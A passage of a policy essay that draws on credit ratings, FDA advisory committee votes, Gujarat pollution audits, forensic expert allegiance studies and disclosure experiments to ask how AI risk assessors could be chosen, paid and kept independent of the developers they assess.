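That defence is reasonable if an investor only wants to know which of two bonds is safer. It is much weaker when a rule depends on the level of risk. Suppose an assessor divides every honest AI risk estimate by five. The assessor would still rank the models correctly, but a model with a true risk of 0.4% would get an estimate of 0.08% and pass a limit of 0.1%.

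### Private ratings at American life insurers

The same dispute is now going on over private letter ratings, which only the issuer and a few investors can see. US life insurers have been buying more and more debt with these ratings. Zawacki (2026) attributes the growth to the expansion of private lending and to insurers' search for higher returns.

According to a Columbia Business School study published in June 2026, life insurers hold $481 billion of privately rated debt, up from $46 billion in 2018. Its share of their bonds rose from 1.5% to about 12% over that period. This debt is mainly securities built from pools of loans or other debt, and bank loans shared by several lenders, according to Institutional Investor. The study found that private ratings "systematically understate credit risk", which lets insurers hold less capital against losses.

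Here the buyer may want a generous rating as much as the seller does. An insurer with an A-rated loan that deserves BB earns the high interest of a risky loan while setting aside the capital for a safe one. Making investors pay for ratings again might therefore not help, because the payer's interest in an accurate rating matters more than whether the payer is a buyer or a seller. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors paid, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields.

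Small agencies have drawn the most criticism. *The transformation of the life insurance industry* (2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned that small agencies may face commercial pressure to give better ratings. This could "lead to inflated assessments of creditworthiness" (quoted in *BIS flags risk of inflated private loan credit ratings*, 2025).

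The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the association of US state insurance regulators, tried to measure the problem by comparing private ratings with those of its own valuation office. The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* reports an average gap of 3.01 notches for small agencies and 1.9 for larger ones. A notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from A to A-minus. In 17 cases the gap was enough to lift a security into investment grade.

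These figures need some caution because, according to KBRA, one of the smaller agencies, the NAIC withdrew the report they came from. KBRA also complains that Fitch used the withdrawn figures to argue that insurers should buy their private ratings from Fitch instead. Both agencies want this business, so each has an interest in the dispute. KBRA disputes the Columbia study too. It told Private Equity Wire that the study's strongest evidence points to "pockets of regulatory sensitivity", not to a general shortage of capital among insurers.

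Since January 2026 the NAIC has had the authority to challenge private ratings, as Insurance Business' *KBRA disputes findings of Columbia private-credit risk paper* reports. Clients still choose the agency, but the regulator doesn't have to accept the resulting rating. This can only work if the regulator has staff who can produce their own rating. The NAIC has a valuation office for that purpose, whereas the agencies that would oversee AI verifiers would have to build most of that capacity.

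### How well the comparison fits AI

AI risk assessments resemble ratings of mortgage securities more than ratings of corporate bonds. Because a company's accounts were public, S&P and Moody's could rate it even if it refused to pay them. The issuer of a CDO could avoid an unwanted rating by withholding details of the assets in the pool. An AI developer can likewise refuse access to its internal models and documents, which leaves an assessor it has turned away unable to publish a comparable assessment.

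The assessors' main advantage over the rating agencies is that METR and Transluce take no fees from the developers they assess. Kolchinsky's team would have been in a much stronger position if Moody's had earned nothing from the deals it rated. An unpaid assessor can still soften its verdicts to keep its access, but it has less to lose than an agency whose whole business depends on fees. Licensed verifiers that developers pay would be more like the rating agencies.

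Refusing fees does not prevent developers from shopping for a favorable assessor, though. If a developer privately asks five unpaid nonprofits for an informal view and then invites only the most reassuring one to do a full assessment, the public gets the lowest of five honest risk estimates. Nobody has shown that developers do this, but it would be hard to detect because no rule requires them to disclose whom they approached. For now, developers have few qualified assessors to choose from.

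Developers also have more to lose than the banks that sold CDOs. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the people who made and packaged the loans believed they could pass the risk on to the next buyer at any time. A developer keeps its model and would face lawsuits and lose customers after a disaster, so it has some reason to want an accurate estimate for its own use. But it could act on an accurate private estimate while publishing a more reassuring one from an outsider.

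The biggest difference is that bond defaults are much more common than AI catastrophes. If an agency puts the default risk of 10,000 similar bonds at 4.15% and the true figure is 5%, it should expect 415 defaults and will see about 500. In normal times, when companies mostly fail for their own separate reasons, chance would hardly ever produce a gap that large. The agency's customers can hold the error against it, although they may have to wait, since many bonds run for ten or twenty years.

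An AI assessor could be wrong by much more than a credit rating agency without anyone finding out, just as an insurer could underestimate a risk fourfold and easily go ten years without a claim. Reputation did most to keep credit ratings strict in the bond market where defaults exposed bad ones, so it should do much less to keep AI assessors strict.

Griffin and colleagues recommended that rating agencies publish their main assumptions, their fees and every adjustment they make by judgment. AI developers could apply the same idea by naming each assessor they approached and publishing each estimate they received, including informal ones. Readers could then correct for shopping among assessors, much as a bond investor could. They would find it harder to spot an assessor that had softened its estimate to be invited back. Researchers found the CDO adjustments by comparing each rating with the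 output of the agency's own model. An estimate based on expert opinion can't be checked this way unless the experts write down their first answers.

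## Drug advisory committees: do financial ties change expert votes?

Bond issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate them, but the outside experts who advise on new drugs in the United States are chosen by a public agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the drug's maker has no say. Many of these experts still do paid work for drug companies or own shares in them. Because they vote in public and must disclose such ties, researchers can check whether experts with ties vote differently from the rest.

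### How the FDA picks its advisers

The FDA has about 30 advisory committees, panels of outside experts that give it non-binding advice. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how members are appointed. The FDA usually invites nominations and then appoints standing members for up to four years, but the health secretary or the FDA commissioner can also appoint people directly.

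The FDA can add temporary members for a single meeting, and has often done so. In 83 meetings that GAO examined for an earlier report, *FDA Advisory Committees* (2008), temporary members made up 42% of the participants. The FDA already knows which drug is under discussion when it picks these members, which gives it considerable influence over the vote.

Before each meeting, members disclose any financial interests linked to the topic, including those of their spouses and dependent children. FDA staff also look for relationships that could make a member seem partial, such as a close friendship with someone at the company. If they find a problem, they can exclude the member or keep them because the committee needs their expertise. A member with a financial conflict needs a waiver to take part, which the FDA can grant only if it finds that the interest is too small to matter or that the need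 for the member outweighs it. The FDA must publish the size of the interest and its reasons for the waiver at least 15 days before the meeting.

GAO examined how the FDA handled members' conflicts of interest at 17 meetings of the committees that review opioids, held between 2018 and 2025. The FDA invited about 29 members to each meeting. It excluded members 15 times (about 3% of invitations), granted one financial waiver, and seven times let members take part despite a relationship that might make them seem partial.

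The committee then discusses the evidence in public and often votes on questions such as whether the FDA should approve a drug. The agency considers the vote but makes the decision itself. It chooses the experts and the questions and decides how much weight to give the answers, but it can't easily hide those answers.

### How the rules have changed

Congress called for fuller disclosure of advisers' interests in 1997. The FDA issued new disclosure rules only in 2002, after the consumer group Public Citizen threatened to sue. A stricter law followed in 2007, after negative publicity, according to Williams (2009) in *FDA Advisory Committee Conflict of Interest*. The law barred anyone whose financial interests the meeting could affect, unless the committee could not get essential expertise any other way, and capped the number of waivers the FDA could grant each year.

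In 2012 Congress removed the cap and went back to the looser tests that apply across the federal government. It also told the FDA to publish guidance on how the agency judges conflicts. More than 13 years later the FDA still had not finished that guidance, according to GAO. Without it, outsiders can't see how staff apply the legal tests.

The FDA commissioner announced in April 2025 that the agency would remove industry representatives from its advisory committees wherever the law allowed. This probably changed the discussions more than the votes, since these representatives could not vote.

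People who have publicly recommended a treatment have a reputation to defend even if they own no shares in it, and that interest is harder to screen for than a financial one. In 2026 the FDA was considering whether to ease restrictions on several peptides, unapproved drugs that are popular with followers of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The agency invited the panelists who would advise it, and *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* (Perrone, 2026) reported that they would include people who promoted the drugs. FDA staff raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. In July the panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides, despite what *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) called a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or worked.

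The rules have also focused less on members who represent patients and consumers. These members may be active in advocacy groups that drug companies help to fund, even if they have never received money from a drug company themselves. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined how many were active in such groups. At some meetings, more than half were, according to *Study*, a RAPS news report on the findings.

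In September 2026 the FDA (2026) began a nationwide drive to recruit scientists and consumer representatives for its committees.

### The votes on Vioxx and Bextra

The best-known dispute over advisers' ties concerned the painkillers Vioxx, Bextra and Celebrex. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004 over heart risks, and in February 2005 the FDA asked a 32-member panel what to do about all three drugs. Lenzer (2005) reported in *FDA advisers warn* that the panel found a serious risk of heart attack and stroke with each drug. The panel asked for the FDA's strongest warning label but did not recommend a ban.

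A week later the New York Times revealed that ten of the 32 members had recently consulted for Merck, Pfizer (which made Bextra and Celebrex) or Novartis (which wanted to sell a similar drug). CBS News' *Was Painkiller Panel Stacked?* repeats the newspaper's recount of the votes, which excluded those ten members. The table gives the numbers.

| Question | The ten with ties | Everyone else | Whole panel |
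|---|---|---|---|
| Should Bextra stay on the market? | 9 yes, 1 no | 8 yes, 12 no | 17 yes, 13 no |
| Should Vioxx be allowed back? | 9 yes, 1 no | 8 yes, 14 no | 17 yes, 15 no |

Two members without ties did not vote yes or no on Bextra. Leaving out the ten members with ties reverses the results on both Vioxx and Bextra. Two members switching from yes to no would also have reversed the Vioxx result, and three would have reversed the Bextra result, so if the ties did influence members, they needed to influence only a few to change the outcome.

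Later accounts often report that 93% of the votes from members with ties favoured the drugs, against 56% of the votes from other members. Those figures understate the gap on the contested drugs because they include Celebrex, which nearly everyone supported. On Bextra and Vioxx alone, members with ties cast 18 of their 20 votes in favour, and the other members cast 16 of their 42.

This difference doesn't prove that the money influenced the votes. Some panel members thought the real division was between doctors who treated arthritis and specialists in drug safety. The vote counts in California Healthline's *Grassley Requests Information on FDA’s COX-2 Inhibitor Panel’s Financial Ties to Industry* support that view. Members from the arthritis committee voted 7–0 for Bextra and 6–1 for Vioxx, while those from the drug safety committee voted 7–2 against Bextra and split 5–5 on Vioxx. A doctor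 who sees patients in pain every day may sincerely give more weight to a drug's benefits, and is also the sort of doctor a painkiller manufacturer hires as a consultant.

The published tallies can't separate the two explanations, because they don't show how many of the ten members with ties were arthritis doctors. If all seven arthritis members who voted for Bextra had ties, the other three members with ties voted 2–1 for the drug, which is too few votes to conclude much from. If none of the seven had ties, the ten members with ties voted 9–1 for Bextra, and the members without ties, excluding those seven, voted 12–1 against it. Specialty would be very unlikely to explain that split.

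The FDA said it had screened the panel under its usual strict ethics rules, the NZ Herald reported. Daniel Troy, a former chief lawyer at the agency, thought that worrying about advisers' past ties reflected "an overly conspiratorial view of the world", according to California Healthline's *10 Members of FDA Advisory Committee on COX-2 Inhibitors Had Past Ties*. The choice of members could have decided these votes even if nobody was corrupt or biased. A panel with fewer arthritis doctors could also have produced the opposite majority.

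### What larger studies found

One meeting can't show whether ties usually matter. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined the transcripts of 221 drug committee meetings held from 2001 to 2004. Lurie worked at Public Citizen, the group that had threatened to sue the FDA, so the researchers were not neutral observers. But they used a fixed procedure to select one yes-or-no question per meeting, and whoever entered the votes could not see which members had ties.

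At least one voting participant disclosed a financial tie at 73% of the meetings, and the FDA hardly ever excluded anyone. But committees with more ties were no more likely to back a drug. Removing the people with ties would not have reversed the result at any of the 43 meetings in the voting analysis where someone had one. The painkiller meeting was therefore unusual. It took place after the study period, and the study would have left it out anyway because the FDA did not classify it as a meeting about a specific product.

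Lurie and colleagues also compared members who sat in the same meeting and saw the same evidence. Members with any tie were 1.1 times as likely to vote for the drug as those without. If 60% of members without ties voted yes, about 66% of those with ties would. Surprisingly, the effect came from members with ties to the drug maker's competitors, who were 1.2 times as likely to vote yes. Members with ties to the maker itself seemed less likely to support the drug, but only 11 meetings were usable for that comparison and the margin of error was very large.

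Someone paid by a competitor should, if anything, want the drug to fail. One explanation in the paper is that people with ties to any drug company are sympathetic to the industry as a whole. Another is that the FDA had already excluded the people with the strongest ties to the drug's maker.

In the same study, without the members who had ties, the margin would have been less favourable to the drug in 31 meetings and more favourable in only eight. This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because many of these votes were unanimous. If a committee votes 12–0 for a drug, removing any three people cuts the margin from 12 to nine, whether or not anyone was biased.

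*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), a much larger study, gave a clearer picture of which ties matter. It analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. Its results are in odds, the chance of a yes vote divided by the chance of a no vote. The table converts them into percentages, assuming a drug on which a member without ties would be equally likely to vote yes or no.

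| Member's ties | Odds of a yes vote, compared with no ties | Chance of a yes vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| The drug's maker and its competitors | 1.16 | 54% |
| Only the drug's maker | 1.49 | 60% |
| Advisory board seat, only for the drug's maker | 4.97 | 83% |

The result for members with ties to both sides could easily have been due to chance. The lack of a clear effect makes some sense, because a scientist who consults for five companies depends less on any one of them and may lose work from one client by helping another. The result doesn't show that such ties are harmless, since an effect of a few percentage points would be hard to detect.

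The figure for advisory boards is so large that some of it probably reflects whom companies invite. A company has little reason to put a known critic of its drug on its board. Its advisers may have voted yes because they already liked the drug, and the fee may have changed nothing. This matters less for anyone assembling a panel, because a panel full of the company's advisers would lean towards the drug whether or not the fees had changed their opinions.

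*Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Riskind, 2019) found less reason to worry about financial ties. Members with conflicts were slightly more likely to vote for approval under the FDA's own narrow definition of a conflict, but less likely to under a broader one. Expertise and other personal characteristics explained the votes better than money did.

The systematic review *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* included 18 studies, which its reviewers assessed as cross-sectional. Such studies compare people who have ties with people who don't, so they can't show how the same person would have voted without the tie, and more data of the same kind would not fix this. On balance, members with a tie to only one company seem to vote somewhat more favourably, but it is much less clear how much of that difference the tie causes.

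### Are experts with ties better experts?

Excluding everyone with a financial tie could leave committees with less expertise. The FDA commissioned a consulting firm, Eastern Research Group, to study this question in *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees* (Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta, 2007). According to FDAnews' *Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest May Be Unavoidable*, the study found that more experienced members were more likely to have needed a waiver. The median financial interest of members with waivers was $14,500. The study concluded that it might not be possible to create committees free of conflicts, and that trying would take FDA time and money.

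FDAnews' *FDA Can Find Unconflicted Advisory Committee Members, Groups Say* (2007) reports that several public interest groups reanalysed the data and told the FDA commissioner that this conclusion did not follow. One of them, the Center for Science in the Public Interest, said in a statement that the data showed "just the opposite", according to Quality Digest's *FDA Could Find Independent Experts* (2007). The FDA had its own reason to welcome a finding that the search was hopeless, because it would have had to do the extra recruiting.

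The best experts plausibly have more ties because companies want to hire them too, as FDA staff and former committee members told GAO for its 2008 report. But GAO also found that the FDA relied heavily on word of mouth, which limited the number of candidates, and that it might have found more by searching more widely. The supply of experts without ties also seems to vary by field. Lurie and colleagues found disclosed ties in 51% of attendances at the anaesthetics committee but only 10% at the reproductive drugs committee. The rate was 20% or less at seven of the 16 committees.

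The Eastern Research Group study also found that members' expertise was not related to the dollar value of their financial interests. If that is right, the FDA could, as a compromise, exclude people with the largest interests and still admit those with small ones, while losing little expertise.

A strict ban can leave a committee without knowledge it needs. In 2005 an FDA panel discussed whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar was dangerous for the heart. Lurie and colleagues note that no cardiologist took part, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict of interest. The panel backed the drug. Soon afterwards, outside cardiologists reanalysed the trial data and reported a higher rate of heart attacks, strokes and deaths with muraglitazar, and the manufacturers later abandoned the drug. A cardiologist on the panel might also have missed the problem, but would have been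 more likely to spot it.

Cooper and Riskind found a similar drawback on a larger scale. After Congress effectively excluded members with conflicts of interest, the committees' average expertise dropped sharply and members became more likely to vote for approval, the opposite of what people worried about industry influence would have wanted. The law may not fully explain these changes, because other things, such as the quality of the drugs, may have changed at the same time.

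However, an expert can be useful without a vote. In one case that Lurie and colleagues describe, the FDA excluded a committee member who had invented a competing product. He disclosed his interest and gave a presentation in the public part of the same meeting, so the committee benefited from his knowledge without giving him a vote.

### When the agency overrules its experts

The FDA can ignore a committee's advice, however carefully it chose the members. It did so with aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug. One of the two main trials had suggested a benefit and the other had not. In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee of 11 whether it was reasonable to treat the positive trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members said no and one was uncertain.

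The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021. It used a faster procedure, under which it can approve a drug for causing a change in the body that is reasonably likely to lead to a benefit. Aducanumab cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The agency had not asked the committee whether clearing amyloid was enough for approval. Three committee members resigned in protest, and congressional investigators later criticised how closely the FDA had worked with Biogen. Biogen discontinued the drug in 2024.

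The agency's reasoning had some merit. In a 2022 trial, lecanemab, another drug that clears amyloid, modestly slowed patients' decline. The procedure is more troubling than the scientific judgment, because the FDA asked its experts one question and then based the approval on a different one.

An agency can also overrule its advisers by being more cautious than they were. In April 2005, two months after the panel had voted 17–13 to keep Bextra on the market, the FDA asked Pfizer to withdraw it, citing dangerous skin reactions as well as the heart risk. Vioxx never returned to the market either. Because the panel's votes were not binding, they did less harm if members with financial ties swung them.

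So it is hard to say in general whether a regulator should have to follow its experts. But in both cases the public knew the vote count and could see that the agency had gone against it. If the FDA had collected the 11 opinions on aducanumab privately, it could have truthfully announced that it had consulted leading experts without revealing what they said.

### When a government replaces the experts

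In June 2025 Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on vaccines. He said the committee had persistent conflicts of interest and had become a rubber stamp for vaccines.

The available evidence gives that reason little support. Two months later, Kanter (who published the 2014 study of drug committees as Pham-Kanter) and colleagues reported in the journal JAMA that the share of the committee's members with a disclosed conflict had fallen from about 43% in 2000 to about 5% in 2024, or about one person on a committee of 17. Disclosures can miss some ties, and people disagree about whether a research grant to someone's university should count. But ties that affected a few members could have been a reason to exclude those members from particular votes, not to remove everyone.

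Medical organisations sued, and in March 2026 a federal judge, Brian Murphy, found that Kennedy had broken the law when he chose the replacements (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*). The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires such panels to be balanced, and Murphy wrote that Kennedy had picked "distinctly unqualified" people. He blocked 13 of them from serving and set aside votes the new committee had taken, including one to weaken the recommendation that newborns receive the hepatitis B vaccine.

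The Trump administration accepted the part of the ruling that cancelled the votes but appealed the block on the 13 members. It argued that the committee could not work because a court might block any new members too. At a hearing on October 6, some appeal judges had doubts about the order. One judge could not tell what legal authority it rested on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*. By then, the committee had not met since March and had cancelled two meetings. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled since the hearing.

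The law let outsiders challenge a one-sided panel, but a ruling took nine months, and the new members voted in the meantime. Afterwards the country had no working committee. Several important AI models come out every year, so a slanted panel could approve quite a few of them in nine months.

The case also shows that staggered terms slow a government's takeover of a panel only if the government can't dismiss members early. GAO notes that the health secretary or the FDA commissioner can remove members of the agency's advisory committees before their terms end. A panel that judged AI risk would be safer if its members could be removed only for specific misconduct, as found by someone other than the minister who disliked the panel's estimates. Otherwise a government could use a conflict-of-interest rule as an excuse to end the panel's independence.

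### How much carries over to AI risk estimates

The recount of the painkiller votes is almost directly relevant to AI release decisions. A rule about conflicts of interest can decide a close result, so it needs to be fixed in advance, like the other choices. Otherwise, someone who already knows the estimates could define "conflict" to exclude people whose estimates they don't want counted.

Ties to several companies seem to be less of a problem than ties to one, but this finding is harder to apply to AI. Drug companies compete over a particular approval, so a consultant's clients often want opposite outcomes. AI developers also compete, and an adviser paid by Anthropic might gain if OpenAI's model were held back. But the developers share an interest in lenient standards, because a high estimate of the danger from one company's model could easily lead a regulator to delay similar models from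 the others. An expert who consults for four developers might therefore have more reason to give a low estimate than one who consults only for a rival of the company under review.

One biased member can also distort an average more than a vote count, since each member of a drug committee has only one vote. If the person who answered 2% in the invented case said 0.2% instead, perhaps out of loyalty to a former employer, the mean would fall from 0.456% to 0.096%, just under the limit, but the median would not change. None of the drug studies measured how far ties shift a numerical estimate, so we don't know whether a change of that size is realistic.

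Drug committees also have much more evidence to work with. Their members usually see results from trials on hundreds or thousands of patients, analysed by the FDA's own scientists, and they still disagree. Estimates of AI catastrophe depend far more on starting assumptions, like those that divided the skeptical and concerned groups in the 2023 debates. A financial disclosure form would show an expert's shares in a developer but not which of those groups the expert belonged to. The legal requirement for balance may therefore be more useful for AI than the rules on waivers, although someone would have to decide what counts as a balanced range of opinion.

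The New York Times could do its recount only because panel members voted under their own names. Anonymous estimates make it easier for experts to be frank, but they would prevent a similar recount for an AI panel. The panel could print each member's financial ties next to their estimate and omit the name, though in a field this small, readers might still guess who some members are. It could instead publish the median with and without the members who have ties, as long as each group is large enough to hide the individuals in it.

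## Changing who appoints and pays the assessor: what experiments found

Experiments can show how a different way of choosing assessors affects their judgments more reliably than past credit ratings or committee votes can, because researchers change the arrangement for some assessors and leave it alone for others. The most useful experiments concern factory pollution in India and psychologists who assess criminals.

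### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the most polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit by outside auditors, who visit three times and measure the pollutants in the waste water and chimney smoke. In the usual system, the factory chose and paid its auditor. Auditors faced strict rules on paper. They needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report.

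Before the experiment described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a full set of measurements at a textile factory, the most common kind, would have cost about 40,000. So some auditors were probably reporting measurements they had never taken.

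The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. A lottery put 233 of them under a reformed system and left the other 240 under the usual one. The reform had four parts.

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory could not replace it.
2. The auditor received 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever it reported.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
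4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end, the researchers also re-checked a sample of factories under the usual system, without using the results to reward or punish anyone. The table compares the two systems.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
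|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' dust readings that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checked dust readings that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the dust limit, but the re-checks found that only 41% did. Auditors under the reformed system still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit, but they gave about 80% fewer false passes.

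Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Part of that difference came from a few extremely dirty factories, and capping the extreme readings reduces it to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an honest audit because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one factory in ten.

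Honest audits changed the factories' behaviour because someone was prepared to act on the results. If an AI developer could release a model whatever the risk estimate was, an honest estimate would probably have less effect.

### Which part of the reform worked

Every factory in the reformed group got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues also expected some of the changes to fail on their own. If a central fund paid the auditors but factories still chose them, factories could keep choosing lenient ones. If factories chose their auditors but the audits were re-checked, auditors known to be lenient would still get more business. And without re-checks, an auditor assigned by lottery for a fee of 24,000 rupees might still not take the measurements.

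Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, but there was no similar jump in the other group. This suggests that the pay mattered, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors whose work had recently been re-checked also became more accurate at factories under the usual system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check there too.

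In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more pollution where the reform applied, so the reform did not work only by attracting more honest firms.

Both clues concern re-checks and accuracy pay, which would be the hardest parts to copy for AI, so it matters a lot whether random assignment helps without them. The best evidence comes from Italy, where mayors used to choose the accountants who audited their towns' budgets. In 2011, during the European debt crisis, the national government replaced the mayor's choice with a random draw. Each town switched when its auditor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015, so Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, could compare towns that switched early with towns that had not switched yet.

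The draw left fewer auditors with personal ties to the towns they audited. The share who lived in the town fell from 31% to less than 1%, and the share with the same surname as a local politician fell from 7% to 1%. Towns then increased their debt repayments by 9% and their budget surpluses by 8%, mainly by collecting property tax from people who had been avoiding it.

Two of Vannutelli's comparisons suggest why the draw worked. The improvement came from towns whose new auditor lived at least an hour away. It was also larger where the previous auditor had been in a first term and so still had a reason to please the mayor, hoping for a second. In small towns, most of the effect came from places that drew an accountant who had not audited towns before. But larger towns, which could draw only accountants with experience auditing towns, also improved.

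This is good evidence that appointment matters by itself, but it is indirect, because Vannutelli measured the towns' finances rather than the accuracy of the audits, and Italian auditors advise towns as well as checking them. An earlier summary by Vannutelli reports that the reform worked better with more expert auditors, so a draw that ignored expertise could lose some of the benefit. The reform was partly reversed in December 2019, when large towns regained the right to choose the head of their audit committee.

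### Psychologists who believed one side had hired them

Factory auditors measure pollution that already exists. Forensic psychologists' work is more like an AI assessor's, because they estimate how likely an offender is to commit another serious crime. In American courts, the prosecution and the defence often hire their own experts, who tend to give scores that favour the side that hired them.

When experts favor the side that hired them, lawyers may have picked experts who already lened their way, or being hired may have changed the experts' judgment. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that studies of real cases can't separate these explanations because they are not true experiments. If the problem in AI is only that developers pick assessors who are already relaxed about the risk, a varied panel would solve most of it. But if being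 hired changes people's estimates, even a worried assessor could become less worried after the developer hired them.

Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues tested this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same case files of sex offenders. They told some experts that they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. In *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (2014), Murrie and Boccaccini explain that the experts were assigned to a side at random, so the two groups should not have differed beforehand.

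The experts used two standard scoring tools. The PCL-R measures psychopathy on a scale from 0 to 40 and depends heavily on the expert's judgment. The Static-99R is more structured and requires less judgment. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores on both tools.

The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the side made no difference. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that the average gap on the PCL-R was about three points in each of the three main cases. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in nearly a third of the pairs.

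"We were surprised by how easy it was to find this 'allegiance effect,'" Murrie said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. Both groups were paid, and nobody offered them more for a particular score, but believing that they were on one side was enough to bias their scores. An AI assessor that refuses the developer's money could still favor the developer if it saw itself as part of the developer's team.

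The experiment had no neutral group, so it can't show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both. This is a problem for public oversight, because a regulator could be in the same position as the prosecution. An assessor working for an agency that obviously wanted to delay a model's release might overestimate the risk.

Later evidence is mixed. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, an experiment with mock expert witnesses, the side that hired participants had no statistically significant effect on how credible they rated a statement. But participants hired by the defence paid more attention to evidence against the statement than those hired by the other side did. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* describes another study, which suggests that the bias may be more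 likely when the evidence is flawed. That would be a concern for estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe, because the evidence has many gaps.

Experts can also slant how they report a score after calculating it honestly. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes a survey of 109 evaluators. Those who usually worked for the defence were more likely to favour ways of reporting a score that made the risk look as low as possible. The survey didn't assign evaluators to sides, so they may have had these preferences before they started working for the defence.

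Nobody has run the forensic experiment with AI assessors, but a rough calculation shows that a similar effect could change a release decision. In the invented pool of five AI estimates, one standard deviation is about a factor of eight, so a shift of 0.85 standard deviations is about a factor of six. An assessor who would otherwise estimate the risk at 0.2%, twice the developer's tolerance limit, would put it at about 0.03% and pass the model. The effect on AI assessors could easily be smaller, since 0.85 was the largest difference in the experiment.

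According to Palo Alto University, the side that hired the experts made less difference to scores on the Static-99R than on the PCL-R. This suggests a partial remedy, since narrow questions with clear scoring rules may leave less room for loyalty to the hiring side. Asking assessors whether they feel biased is unlikely to help much. In follow-up surveys, Murrie and Boccaccini found that experts knew about the bias in general but often did not think they were vulnerable themselves.

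### Whether disclosure is enough

An easier reform is to disclose the conflict of interest without removing it. In theory, readers can then discount the assessor's estimate.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested the effect of disclosing a conflict of interest. Volunteers guessed how much money was in a jar of coins, with advice from someone who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high, and some of those advisers had to disclose this. Those who disclosed it gave more exaggerated advice than those who did not, and the people they advised did not discount it enough.

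The extra exaggeration has two likely explanations. Advisers who have given a warning may feel morally free to push their own interest. They may also raise their figure because they expect the listener to discount it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a jar holds $20. An adviser with a hidden interest says $24, and the listener takes off $1 and guesses $23. After disclosing the interest, the adviser says $28. The disclosure makes the listener more suspicious, so they take off $3, but their guess of $25 is further from the true amount than their guess without the disclosure.

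A follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), found that people discounted biased advice better when they could see it alongside unbiased advice. This is an argument for publishing a developer's own estimate next to one from an assessor the developer did not choose.

Advisers usually have a reputation to protect. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, added reputation to a similar experiment with coin jars. They concluded that compulsory disclosure could still make matters worse, but might be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. The second conclusion is less reassuring for AI, because the clients in the experiment wanted the truth themselves, whereas AI assessors depend on developers for access and the public most needs an accurate estimate.

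Other experiments have found that disclosure does less harm, or even helps, when advisers get feedback, face penalties for bad advice or have professional norms to live up to. Cain and Banker (2020) doubt that these results apply outside the laboratory. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, they argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain helped write the original paper and has a reason to defend it, but the objection seems fair, because an assessor who leans towards an AI developer probably believes the estimate.

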